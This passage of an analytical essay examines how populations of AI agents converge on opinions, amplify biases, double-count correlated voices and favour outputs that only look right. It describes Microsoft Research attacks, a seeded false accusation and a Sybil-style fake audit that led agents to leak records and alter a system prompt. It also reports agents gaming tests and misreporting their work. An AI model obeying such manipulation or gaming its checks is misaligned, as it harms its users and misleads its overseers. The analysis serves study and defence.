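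The experiment used nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and several sizes of Gemma, Qwen and Llama. It tested 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most were political, such as gun control against gun rights, and a few were trivial, such as pizza against pasta. A typical group had 50 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, one agent saw a shuffled list of the other 49 agents' opinions under random names and had to reply with one of the two options. The agent had no memory of earlier steps and did not see its own previous opinion.

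Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently moved to self-identification. When 70% started with biological sex classification, some runs returned to self-identification and others moved further away from it. When 90% started with biological sex classification, nearly every run stayed there. De Marzo and colleagues use the term "collective misalignment" for a group ending up with the opposite opinion to the one it would reach from an even start, regardless of which opinion is right.

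The effect depended on both the question and the model. Gemma groups always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, however they started, and Llama 3.1 8B groups always returned to favouring gender self-identification. De Marzo and colleagues fitted the pull and the leaning for each model and question, then used the equation to predict which questions could leave a group stuck on the opinion it did not favour. These made up more than 60% of the questions for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Getting stuck requires a pull above 1, so Gemma's pull must have exceeded 1 on at least those questions. Within each family, the larger model tended to have the stronger pull, though the difference was pronounced only for Qwen 2.5.

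A test of the prediction used 20 random questions per model and started groups with 95% of agents holding the disfavoured opinion. The equation separated the groups that kept that opinion from those that returned to the favoured one. Rewording the prompt did not change the shape of the curve, but it moved some questions into or out of the region.

These results support the claim that a group can get stuck, but they are weaker evidence that each member would have answered differently alone. The fitted leaning comes from prompts that list other agents' opinions, and a model may respond differently to an evenly split list than to no list. Strong leanings also persisted when the majority disagreed, and none of the questions asked an agent to do anything harmful. If safety training produces strong leanings against harmful acts, a majority may have much less effect on those leanings.

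### Tipping points

A group that shares one opinion can switch to the other if enough "committed" or "stubborn" agents, which never change their opinion, join it. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 committed agents to a group of 50 Gemma agents that all held "biological sex classification". The 50 agents switched and did not switch back when the committed agents were removed. On renewable energy, 225 committed agents could force a shift, but the group switched back as soon as they left.

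The shift therefore reverses unless the new opinion can sustain itself. In the worked example, 50 ordinary agents start at B, the opinion they slightly prefer. According to the paper's equations, 14 agents committed to A are too few to tip them, but 15 are enough. After those 15 leave, the group stays at 96.5% A. Moving it back would take only about six agents committed to B, because the group's slight preference for B now helps.

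In the experiments, the measured tipping points clustered around the predicted ones. For some questions, fewer than a tenth as many committed agents were enough to tip a group of 50 or more. The agents respond to the opinions they see, so someone who faked those opinions could have the same effect without adding any agents.

Agents in this experiment have no memory, but the group's current opinions still reflect earlier events. Two groups with the same members and the same number of committed agents can hold opposite views because one of them previously faced more pressure from the other side.

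### The naming game

In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, each agent sees the opinions of the whole group. Groups can also converge when each agent sees only one partner at a time, as in the naming game. Researchers have used this game since the 1990s to study how people or machines come to use the same words.

In the classic naming game, a speaker offers a word from its list. If the listener already has the word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. When random pairs repeat this exchange, the whole population eventually settles on one word. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reports that a language model acting as the listener can depart from this rule in two ways. It may reject a word already on its list, or it may accept an unfamiliar word and discard all its others. The second departure makes a listener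 easier to convert than it would be under the classic rule.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) used a version in which both partners choose at once. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random from a population of 24, and each chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if they differed, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt included the results of its last five games and an instruction to maximise its own points. It did not include the fact that the agent belonged to a population, and nothing rewarded agreement across the group.

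Groups of agents converged on a single letter with all four models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. All but the oldest Llama did so within 15 rounds, by which point each agent had played about 30 games. Groups of 200 also converged, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet.

### Bias that appears in the group

If all the letters were equally attractive, each should win about equally often. To test this, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. They first asked thousands of agents with empty memories to choose, then ran 40 populations per model.

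| Model | Chose M with empty memory | Populations that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

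The individual choices were statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss, yet every population of the two newer Llama models settled on M. The result for Claude is much weaker, because a split at least as uneven as its 26 to 14 would occur about 8% of the time if M and Q were equally likely to win.

The bias comes from how agents respond to their history. After a match, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched to its partner's. These habits favor neither letter, but by the third game agents had begun to favor M. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, chose M next in 85% of cases, while one that had failed with Q and then M chose Q in only 45%. Averaged over the likely histories, the chance of choosing M was 56%. Each extra M then enters another agent's memory, so the advantage grows.

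The group therefore amplified a bias that each agent already had, but that no test of an agent with an empty memory could detect. Testing a single agent with many different histories could have revealed it.

### Committed minorities

In the same study, Flint Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents, which always played the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert everyone else. For Llama 3, one in a population of 48 could overturn agreement on Q, while Llama 2 needed 16 out of 24, a majority, to overturn agreement on M. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

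The 2% figure for Llama 3 applies to the letter that the population would abandon most easily, while overturning the letter M took 12.5%. These agents also remembered only three games, and the result rests on three runs. No single critical share applies to language models in general.

### The dispute over training data

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the models may have been reproducing their training data. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat the matched word. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the game's rules make a matched word more likely to win, so convergence is partly built in.

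Flint Ashery and colleagues argued in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the models played as if they had one opponent. If every pair had kept its first match, different pairs would have stuck to different letters and the population would not have agreed. Recognising the game would also not explain why committed agents can overturn a settled convention, or why Llama 3.1 abandons one letter by itself.

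The reply is convincing on collective bias and tipping. Whether agents conform because of something they read in training also matters little for ecosystem risk, since deployed agents have the same training. The objection is stronger against generalising from the game to ordinary work, because a model that recognises a coordination game may try harder to match its partner than it would in a task such as comparing suppliers.

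### How group size changes the result

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by most of the same team, examines what happens as the population grows. The team tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. The agents chose between the two words in one of eleven socially loaded pairs, such as "man" and "woman".

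Running a language model for every move would have been too expensive. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five games can have only 1,365 different memories, including the empty one, so Flint and colleagues measured how likely each model was to choose each word given each memory. They then simulated agents that followed those probabilities. The simulations closely matched direct runs with the models. The simulated populations ranged from two agents to a million, according to a university press release by Quadir.

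Interaction sometimes amplified individual preferences, sometimes produced a group preference from neutral individuals, and sometimes reversed individual preferences. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Individual agents had nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his" in all four models, yet populations of QwQ and Phi converged on "her" and those of GPT-4o and Llama on "his".

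Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and almost always with 1,000. In a small group, a word that does well by chance in the first few games soon fills every agent's memory. This early luck averages out as the group grows, so slight differences in how the model treats the two words decide the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

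For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents with memory *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent with memory *i* ends up with memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. Then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The first term counts agents that leave memory *k* because they play another game, and the sum counts those that arrive at it. A population stops changing when the two balance. They always balance when every agent agrees on the same word, but that agreement is stable only if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. For most combinations of model and word pair, agreement was stable either on both words or only on the favoured one. When both were stable, a large population that started with empty memories still always reached the favoured word. For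 two word pairs, large Llama populations never reached agreement.

This weakens the comparison with human conventions, which could usually have turned out differently. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that whether such an outcome counts as a norm can depend on the size of the population, the model and the options. In a large population of identical agents, the winning word is better understood as a property of the model that becomes visible only in a group. This makes the outcome easier to anticipate, because a developer can simulate the population before deploying it.

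### Who meets whom

In all the experiments described so far, any agent could meet or see any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the same simulated agents on networks where each could play only its neighbours. When every agent had four neighbours, agreement took up to 12 times as long.

The links between agents occasionally changed which word won. When GPT-4o populations chose between "tall" and "short", they settled on "tall" in at least 99.5% of runs if any two agents could meet, but on "short" in at least 94.5% of runs if each agent had four fixed neighbours. Only the links differed, so this result meets the test for an effect of the interaction graph. However, in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network.

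Position mattered much more for committed agents. In a network of 10,000 agents with large hubs, the median share needed to overturn a convention was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest links. In every condition, overturning a convention took the fewest committed agents when they started at the hubs, which were also the most dangerous place for an outbreak to begin.

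For most models, even with random placement, the favoured word was easier to overturn on a network than when everyone could meet, so an experiment without a network may overstate how stable a population is. In Phi-4 populations, overturning the word took a median of 29% of agents when everyone could meet, but 13% when each agent had four neighbours. For Llama, the share rose from 24% to 31%.

### From the experiments to deployed agents

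The designs of these experiments favour convergence. The "agents" are single model calls, or probabilities measured from them, with no tools and no task beyond choosing. An agent asked to pick pizza or pasta after reading a list of other agents' preferences has almost nothing else to go on. It also cannot abstain, because De Marzo and colleagues discarded invalid replies and kept the agent's old opinion. In the naming game, the goal is to match, so agreement is a success, just as it is useful for a team to settle on one file format.

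Agents had no memory or a memory of three to five games, so they could not recall why they had once held another view. They also had little chance to reason, because De Marzo and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum, and Flint Ashery and colleagues asked for the answer before the explanation. Current agents usually reason before they act, which could help them notice that a majority has offered no argument, but these results don't show how much it would help.

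Some results suggest that convergence does not depend entirely on the bare design. When Flint and colleagues let agents add short justifications to their choices, groups still developed biases that individuals lacked, and these biases grew with group size. De Marzo and colleagues found that the pull stayed the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500, while the leaning tended to weaken. However, Flint and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that could see the whole population failed to agree when the population exceeded a certain size.

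Another reason for caution is that De Marzo's and Flint's teams both used one model per population. Flint and colleagues leave mixed groups to future work. Most pairs of models in De Marzo and colleagues' study leaned the same way across questions, so combining them would often leave the shared leaning in place. But a group containing both GPT-4o and QwQ would have some agents pushing towards "his" and others towards "her". Mixing models probably helps most on questions where they disagree.

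In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) propose testing such explanations by changing one feature of the interaction at a time, such as what agents can see, how much they remember or whether they share a model. They applied this method to a simulated news feed modelled on Moltbook, varying each item's displayed like count separately from its position. On a real platform, the two tend to change together, so an observer may be unable to tell which one agents follow.

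Outside evidence should make the biggest difference, because it gives an agent a reason to disagree, but agents with such evidence sometimes give in anyway. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), an agent's accuracy on questions with correct answers fell as more agents opposed it, and also when its opponents were more capable or made longer arguments. These opponents were trying to mislead the agent, so the decline may be larger than it would be in a team that had made a mistake.

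Steadier agents could help a group correct a mistake. Suppose that in the worked example A is the wrong supplier and 50 agents have settled on it. Six more agents would tip the group back to the right answer if they checked the price lists and kept reporting B, whatever the majority thought. They might not if they checked the prices but then gave way to the majority.

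## How repeated claims come to count as evidence

A majority is good evidence when its members have checked the claim separately. In the invented office, the three agents agreed on a supplier without doing this. An echo chamber like theirs arises when an agent counts several messages as independent evidence even though they share a source, a model or a prompt.

The error can reinforce itself without anyone checking the claim. One agent makes the claim and others repeat it. Some add details, perhaps because a message with a reason looks more useful than a bare "I agree". A later reader mistakes these messages for separate observations because their details differ, and states the claim more confidently. If votes or comments decide which posts agents see, the busy thread reaches more readers, and some of them repeat the claim.

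*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopted a source's errors more often when the errors matched answers the models already leaned towards. Agents built on the same model tend to lean towards the same wrong answers, so they are poorly suited to catching one another's mistakes.

The reasoning attached to a claim can also persuade other agents. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models, having three copies of the same model discuss questions over several rounds. With one of the models, another agent's reasoning moved the reader about twice as far towards that agent's answer as the answer alone did. When agents changed their answers after reading others, the researchers could identify the new answer before the agent had written any reasoning in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. The figure was 13%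 to 35% when agents reconsidered alone. An agent may therefore accept a conclusion before writing reasons for it, and the next agent to read those reasons can mistake them for further evidence.

### An accusation with 299 comments

Microsoft Research triggered the whole loop on its internal platform. An attacker persuaded one agent to post a false claim on the forum that a target agent was behaving suspiciously. The attacker then nudged a few other agents to upvote the post and add false support, but never posted anything itself.

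The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that had posted the accusation wrote 108 of them, so the other 41 averaged fewer than five each. Some invented supporting details, for example that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

Every comment against the target traced back to one invented claim, so the thread contained no evidence. Microsoft Research describes only one such campaign and does not separate the support the attacker arranged from the support other agents made up on their own. The test therefore shows that a pile-on can happen, but not how much an attacker has to do to cause one.

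### What correlated voices are worth

A standard formula gives the value of voices that are neither fully independent nor mere copies. Suppose that *n* agents estimate the same quantity, that their errors all have variance *v*, and that the errors of any two agents have correlation *r*. The correlation is 0 if one agent's error gives no hint of another's and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the agents' average is then

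*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

The average of *m* independent estimates has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voices that would be worth as much as the group:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For 42 agents with *r* = 0.5, *m* is 42/21.5, or about 2.

| Correlation of errors | 3 agents | 42 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 42 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 8.2 | 9.9 |
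| 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

As a group of agents grows, the number of independent agents it is worth approaches a ceiling of 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between its members. At a correlation of 0.5, a group of any size is worth no more than two independent agents.

The formula assumes that all agents are equally reliable and that every pair has the same correlation. If the errors also follow a normal distribution, it measures the group's information exactly (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*). For yes-or-no votes it is only a guide. Estimating *r* takes many questions with known answers, so a single thread is not enough. The 42 agents in Microsoft's test did not contribute equally, and if they all relied on the first post, their correlation was close to 1.

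An error correlation of 0.5 is realistic for agents that run on related models. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the errors of 21 AI judges that checked product labels and found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes, although it did better than any single judge.

Mixing models from different developers adds less independent evidence than the number of models suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. With an average correlation of 0.39 between them, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. A second calculation, which did not assume equal correlations, gave almost the same result. The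 panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with the same error rates but independent errors. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases.

These judges never read one another's answers. Their correlation comes from the models, and a tester can measure it without connecting them, so it is not an ecosystem risk by itself. But communication can greatly increase the correlation. In the experiment by Batra and colleagues, agents either read one another's responses or reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after working alone. By the formula, these figures correspond to correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 with debate and 0.21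 to 0.38 without it.

High correlation can be harmless, as when one agent finds a proof and convinces the other two. Counting their agreement as three separate findings would still be a mistake. In this experiment, unanimous wrong answers were also 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after three rounds of debate than without debate. The models had only 8 to 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may be harder to sway.

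### Confirmation from the attacker's own accounts

A cautious agent might ask others to confirm a strange request. In a second test by Microsoft Research, the attacker exploited this caution by registering three accounts with official-sounding names and using each to message the same agent about an audit that did not exist. The messages were worded differently and arrived at slightly different times. Each named the other two accounts as independent auditors who could confirm the request, so an agent that checked with them would be asking the attacker. Security researchers call one party's use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

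Many agents complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had corresponded with, a summary of each conversation, timestamps and message counts. A second worked through a checklist and disclosed its earlier interactions. A third ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt. A fourth reported that it had already completed the verification, but the system logs had no record of it.

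Other agents refused. One replied that "a chorus is not a credential", and another called the approach "social engineering by consensus". Microsoft Research does not report how many agents were in each group or which models they ran on, so it is hard to tell whether the refusals came from better models, different instructions or earlier experience on the platform.

### Majorities, authority and retelling

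Groups of agents can also give weight to the wrong signals when nobody is attacking them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in a series of small simulations, reported in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. In one, ten agents discussed a false news story for five rounds. Seven searched popular outlets, where the story had wide coverage, and three checked specialist sources, which carried the correction. A separate summary agent then gave the verdict.

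The summary agent called the story true in 6 of 10 runs. Huang and colleagues suggest that it conformed to a false majority, but by their own counts, more agents had judged the story fake than true in four of those six runs. The summary agent may instead have given weight to the popularity of the sources, which would itself be a counting error because repeated shares of one report are not separate reports. This is only a guess, because there was no comparison that left out the popularity figures.

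A second simulation gives better evidence of majority influence. Ten agents debated how to fix a phone that overheated. Analysts who had read customer reviews favoured slowing the processor, and engineers who had read diagnostic logs favoured a software patch, which was the right answer. A moderator began with an instruction to prefer one of the two fixes. In eight runs the majority opposed that preference, and in seven of them the moderator switched to the majority's view, four times to the wrong answer and three times to the right one. In two other runs the moderator switched from the wrong answer to the right one even though the analysts outnumbered the engineers.

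A test of deference to authority gave a more clear-cut result. Five agents handled a medical case in sequence. The second proposed the treatment that clinical guidelines recommend, and the third, playing a senior clinician with strong biases, proposed a worse one. The last two were an auditor and a summariser. When their prompts did not mention the clinician's standing, the final plan followed the guidelines in all ten runs. When the prompts stressed the clinician's experience, the final plan was the worse one in all ten, even though the same prompts warned that authorities could be wrong. This complete reversal suggests that the wording decided the outcome in this pipeline, though a different description might have had a weaker effect.

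Batra and colleagues found that, in all three of their models, a stated track record influenced the reader more than professional status did. A professor with a poor record was less persuasive than an agent with no description. This is a sensible way to weigh sources if the record is real.

Retelling can also remove the doubts that came with a claim. In another simulation by Huang and colleagues, an engineer agent interpreted a technical report on a product, a designer turned the interpretation into an advertisement, and a product manager polished it. Each agent saw only the text from the one before. GPT-5 scored how far the advertisement had drifted from the report, from 1 for full agreement to 10 for fabrication. Scores of 4 to 6 mean that the text left out important limits, and 7 or 8 means severe inaccuracies. The averages for five products ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. Advertisements are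 prone to exaggeration, so a chain of agents writing an incident report would probably drift less.

### Sound judgements that agents do not use

Agents sometimes accept bad advice that they could have recognised as bad. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 24 tasks that involved finding a safe download, picking the best online deal or choosing a code change that fixed a security flaw. Without advice, the models solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average. An adviser that knew the right answer then tried either to help or to mislead them. Helpful advice raised success by 19.9 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6.

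The researchers also asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful to the task) to 1 (ideal). Malicious advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. The models could usually tell the two apart when asked, but they did not reliably use this ability when choosing what to do.

Two remedies made use of this ability. A warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18.1 points of the loss. A more elaborate program recovered 36.4 points. It asked the model for its own choice without showing it the advice, asked separately how good the advised action was, and then weighed the two. Both remedies also lowered success with helpful advice, by 15.6 points with the warning and 17.2 with the program. Distrusting other agents does little harm to an agent that is rarely wrong by itself, but it may do more harm than good if the agent depends on their knowledge.

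### When discussion beats voting

Letting agents talk might help because one may notice another's mistake. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested how much this contributes by comparing a group of five agents that debated to a group of five that voted without talking. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% across seven benchmarks, the best form of debate 73.8%, and voting alone 76.9%. The order was the same with a small Llama model. Debate beat voting on some individual benchmarks, but most of the gain came from having several answers to combine.

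Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of belief. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight, and its chance of choosing an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every neighbour that gave it. If identical agents start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one, each has a 75% chance of being right. An agent that reads four replies can expect three right and one wrong, which would bring its weights to 6 and 2 and leave its chance at 75%. An individual agent's chance may rise or fall in a given debate, but on average it stays the same.

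Voting does better because it uses the differences between agents. If five agents are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Discussion before the vote tends to make their answers more alike, so the vote can correct fewer errors.

In the model, a message is only a vote, and a right answer has no advantage over a wrong one. Debate can do better when the exchange favours correct answers. It improved when Choi and colleagues made correct answers more likely to survive from one round to the next. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares their theory with one by Hu and colleagues, in which agents infer an underlying concept from one another's responses. Hu's theory predicts that debate beats the initial vote under certain conditions. Batra and colleagues found a small advantage for debate,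 1.2 points over the initial vote, in two of their three models.

Differences between the participants also seem to matter. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. The debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41% to 58%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Some judges also deliberated in panels. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. The opposite happened in diverse panels, although no panel method significantly improved the accuracy of AI groups.

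These results suggest that, as a rough rule, voting is safer when the agents are near copies with the same information, because their messages then add little to the votes. Discussion is more useful when one agent knows something that the others can check, such as a price list or a step in a calculation. A group can use both if its agents answer separately and record those answers before the discussion. The minority's answers are worth keeping too. In *Minority Sentinel* (Chuan He, 2026), three different models debated questions from six benchmarks, and the minority was right in about a quarter of the cases where they disagreed.

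### Independence checks and source tracing

Microsoft Research recommends independence checks and provenance logs, and advises that agents not believe a claim merely because several peers repeat it. An independence check tests whether a claim's supporters observed anything themselves, and whether they did so before reading one another. In the false audit, the agent would have needed to confirm the claim through a route that the three accounts had not supplied, such as asking its owner.

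A simpler remedy is to tell agents to count each source only once, but this can make their answers less accurate. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and asked how likely a statement was to be true. The prompt explained how closely the reports from one source depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the exact answer. When the three reports from each source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without further help. When told to count only the first report from each source, they ignored useful evidence and were off by about 21 percentage points. The same instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies.

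Some strong models can therefore weigh dependent reports well if they know how the reports are related. Agents in a shared channel rarely have this information. A provenance log could supply it and record whether anyone had checked the claim. The platform should keep the log itself, because senders can lie about their sources. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that attributing a statement to a source changed how much weight models gave it, even when nothing confirmed the attribution.

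Labeling a stored claim "unverified" may not be enough to make agents doubt it. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that agents ignored the label and responded to how confident the claim's wording was. They discounted most hedged statements, but most models treated "reportedly" like a plain assertion. Kwon recommends keeping the original tentative wording when a program condenses a conversation into stored facts.

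Better counting also cannot supply evidence that nobody has collected. Kohli tried several ways of weighting the nine judges' votes, but none closed more than 11% of the gap to an independent panel, even with access to the correct answers. For the accusation on Microsoft's forum, a provenance log could have traced the comments back to one post, but someone would still have had to check the access records to find out whether the target had been probing for permissions.

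## How votes and automatic checks favour output that only looks right

Agents that work together often choose among one another's outputs. Many agents produce candidates, an easily obtained signal ranks them, and other agents copy or build on the winners. The signal may be a count of votes or downloads, a score from another language model, or a set of tests that every agent can see. Such signals depend partly on how good the work is and partly on how good it looks, so a candidate may win mainly because of its looks. This can happen without any agent intending it. In the invented office, the tidy summary with the wrong price could outrank the untidy post with the right one, even though the summary's writer was trying to help.

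Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The program passed its tests but was useless. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report a subtler case from the research group Epoch AI, which gave its own work to AI models. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that limited the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own output limit had caused them. In a vote on the write-up, voters would probably prefer a surprising finding to an admission that the experiment had gone wrong.

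### The best of a hundred outputs

Suppose an output's score is its quality plus its appearance, where appearance means anything that raises the score without improving the work. Both are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, with standard deviations of 1 for quality and 2 for appearance. The score then has a variance of 1² + 2² = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24.

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 2.51 × 2.24 = 5.6. Quality contributes one fifth of the variance, so on average it accounts for one fifth of the winning score, or about 1.1, and appearance accounts for the other 4.5. Choosing by quality alone would have given an average quality of about 2.5.

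Choosing by the poor signal is still better than picking at random, which would give an average quality of 0. But the group gets less than half of the available quality, and anyone who treats the score as the winner's true quality greatly overestimates the winner.

Let *a* be the standard deviation of appearance, which a better check lowers, and let *m* be the average number of standard deviations by which the highest draw exceeds the mean (2.51 for 100 outputs). The winner's expected quality is then *m*/√(1 + *a*²), and its expected appearance is *a*² times as large.

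| Standard deviation of appearance | Winner's quality | Winner's appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

Producing more outputs is a poor substitute for a better check. Reducing the standard deviation of appearance from 2 to 1 raises the winner's quality to 1.8. Keeping the original check and producing 10,000 outputs instead of 100 raises it only to 1.7, while the winner's appearance rises to 6.9.

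Averaging the scores of four judges would also halve the standard deviation, if different things fooled each judge. But some of the same things fool judges built on related models. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for correlated voices gives the average score an appearance variance of 2.5, and the winner's quality is 1.3. Even an unlimited number of such judges would raise the winner's quality only to about 1.4.

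Quality and appearance may also be correlated. Careful agents may write more clearly, and at a correlation of 0.5 the winner's quality rises to 1.9. But an agent that uses its limited steps on polish has fewer left for checking, which could make the correlation negative. At −0.25 the winner's quality falls to 0.6, and at −0.5 it falls to zero. If the correlation is more negative than that, the group would do better by picking at random.

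### What repeated copying adds

The effect of further rounds depends on the kind of error the check makes. An output may score well by luck, such as when the judge happened to be lenient. Scoring it again removes the luck, and the average winner in the example would drop from 5.6 to 1.1. But if a feature of the output itself makes it look right, such as a confident tone or a trick that satisfies the tests, every copy inherits that feature and scores well again.

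*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) draws a similar distinction for reinforcement learning, in which a program called a verifier scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Some verifiers make errors at a constant rate. Others make systematic errors, which the model may learn to trigger or avoid, so the error rate can change during training. The model's true performance could take longer to reach the level it would reach with a perfect verifier, level off below it, or collapse.

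Suppose 100 agents start each round from the last winner, keep its quality and appearance, and add independent changes of the same size as before. Each round then adds 1.1 to quality and 4.5 to appearance. After five rounds, the winner has a score of 28 but a quality of only 5.6. Selecting by quality would have raised quality to 12.5.

This is still progress, but it assumes that changes are as likely to improve the work as to damage it. Changes to a finished program or report more often do damage. If the average change lowers quality by 1.5, each round lowers the winner's quality by about 0.4 but raises its score by 4.1, so anyone who watches only the score sees steady improvement. With the better check, where appearance has a standard deviation of 1, quality rises by about 0.3 per round. The same agents can therefore improve or worsen their shared work depending on how it is ranked, and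 the test for ecosystem risk checks for this kind of dependence.

Real systems also show the gap between score and quality. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) describe loops in which a model revises its answer after feedback from a verifier. These loops stall when the verifier's scores keep rising but accuracy stops improving.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, goes further and calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective". The arithmetic supports a weaker claim. Some of the winning score will nearly always come from appearance, but quality can rise at the same time, by an amount that depends on how easily agents can exploit the check. The paper proposes to keep improving the verifier as the agents improve. In the example, replacing the check each round would make the score from appearance a matter of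 luck again instead of something inherited, because a trick that fooled the old check might not fool the new one.

How a group uses its judge also matters. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) examined models that handle images and text and learn from a verifier's choices between responses. Keeping only the choices in which the verifier was most confident raised the precision of the chosen responses from 0.52 to 0.87. Filtering by the spread between the scores lowered it from 0.52 to 0.47, so a stricter filter can make the selected examples worse.

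These studies looked at training individual models, where selection changes the model itself. In a population of agents with fixed models, selection works through posts, code and files, which agents may ignore, misread or correct. The effect should be in the same direction, but its size could be very different.

### Judges that prefer their own writing

A language model used as a judge may reward its own way of writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, defines this self-preference as a model scoring its own outputs above others' when human readers consider them equally good. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) discusses several explanations. A model's outputs may sometimes be better, but the bias persists in studies that account for quality. The model may also give higher scores to familiar text, or the same standard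 of good style may shape both how it writes and how it scores.

Self-preference does little harm when every candidate comes from the judge's own model, because it raises all the scores alike, but it matters in mixed groups. Suppose that 50 of the 100 outputs in the example come from the judge's model and each gets one extra point. An output from the judge's model then wins about three times in four, although the two halves are equally good. If agents copy the winners, each round contains more of the favoured style and fewer alternatives. Someone who looks at the results later might conclude that the judge's model does the best work.

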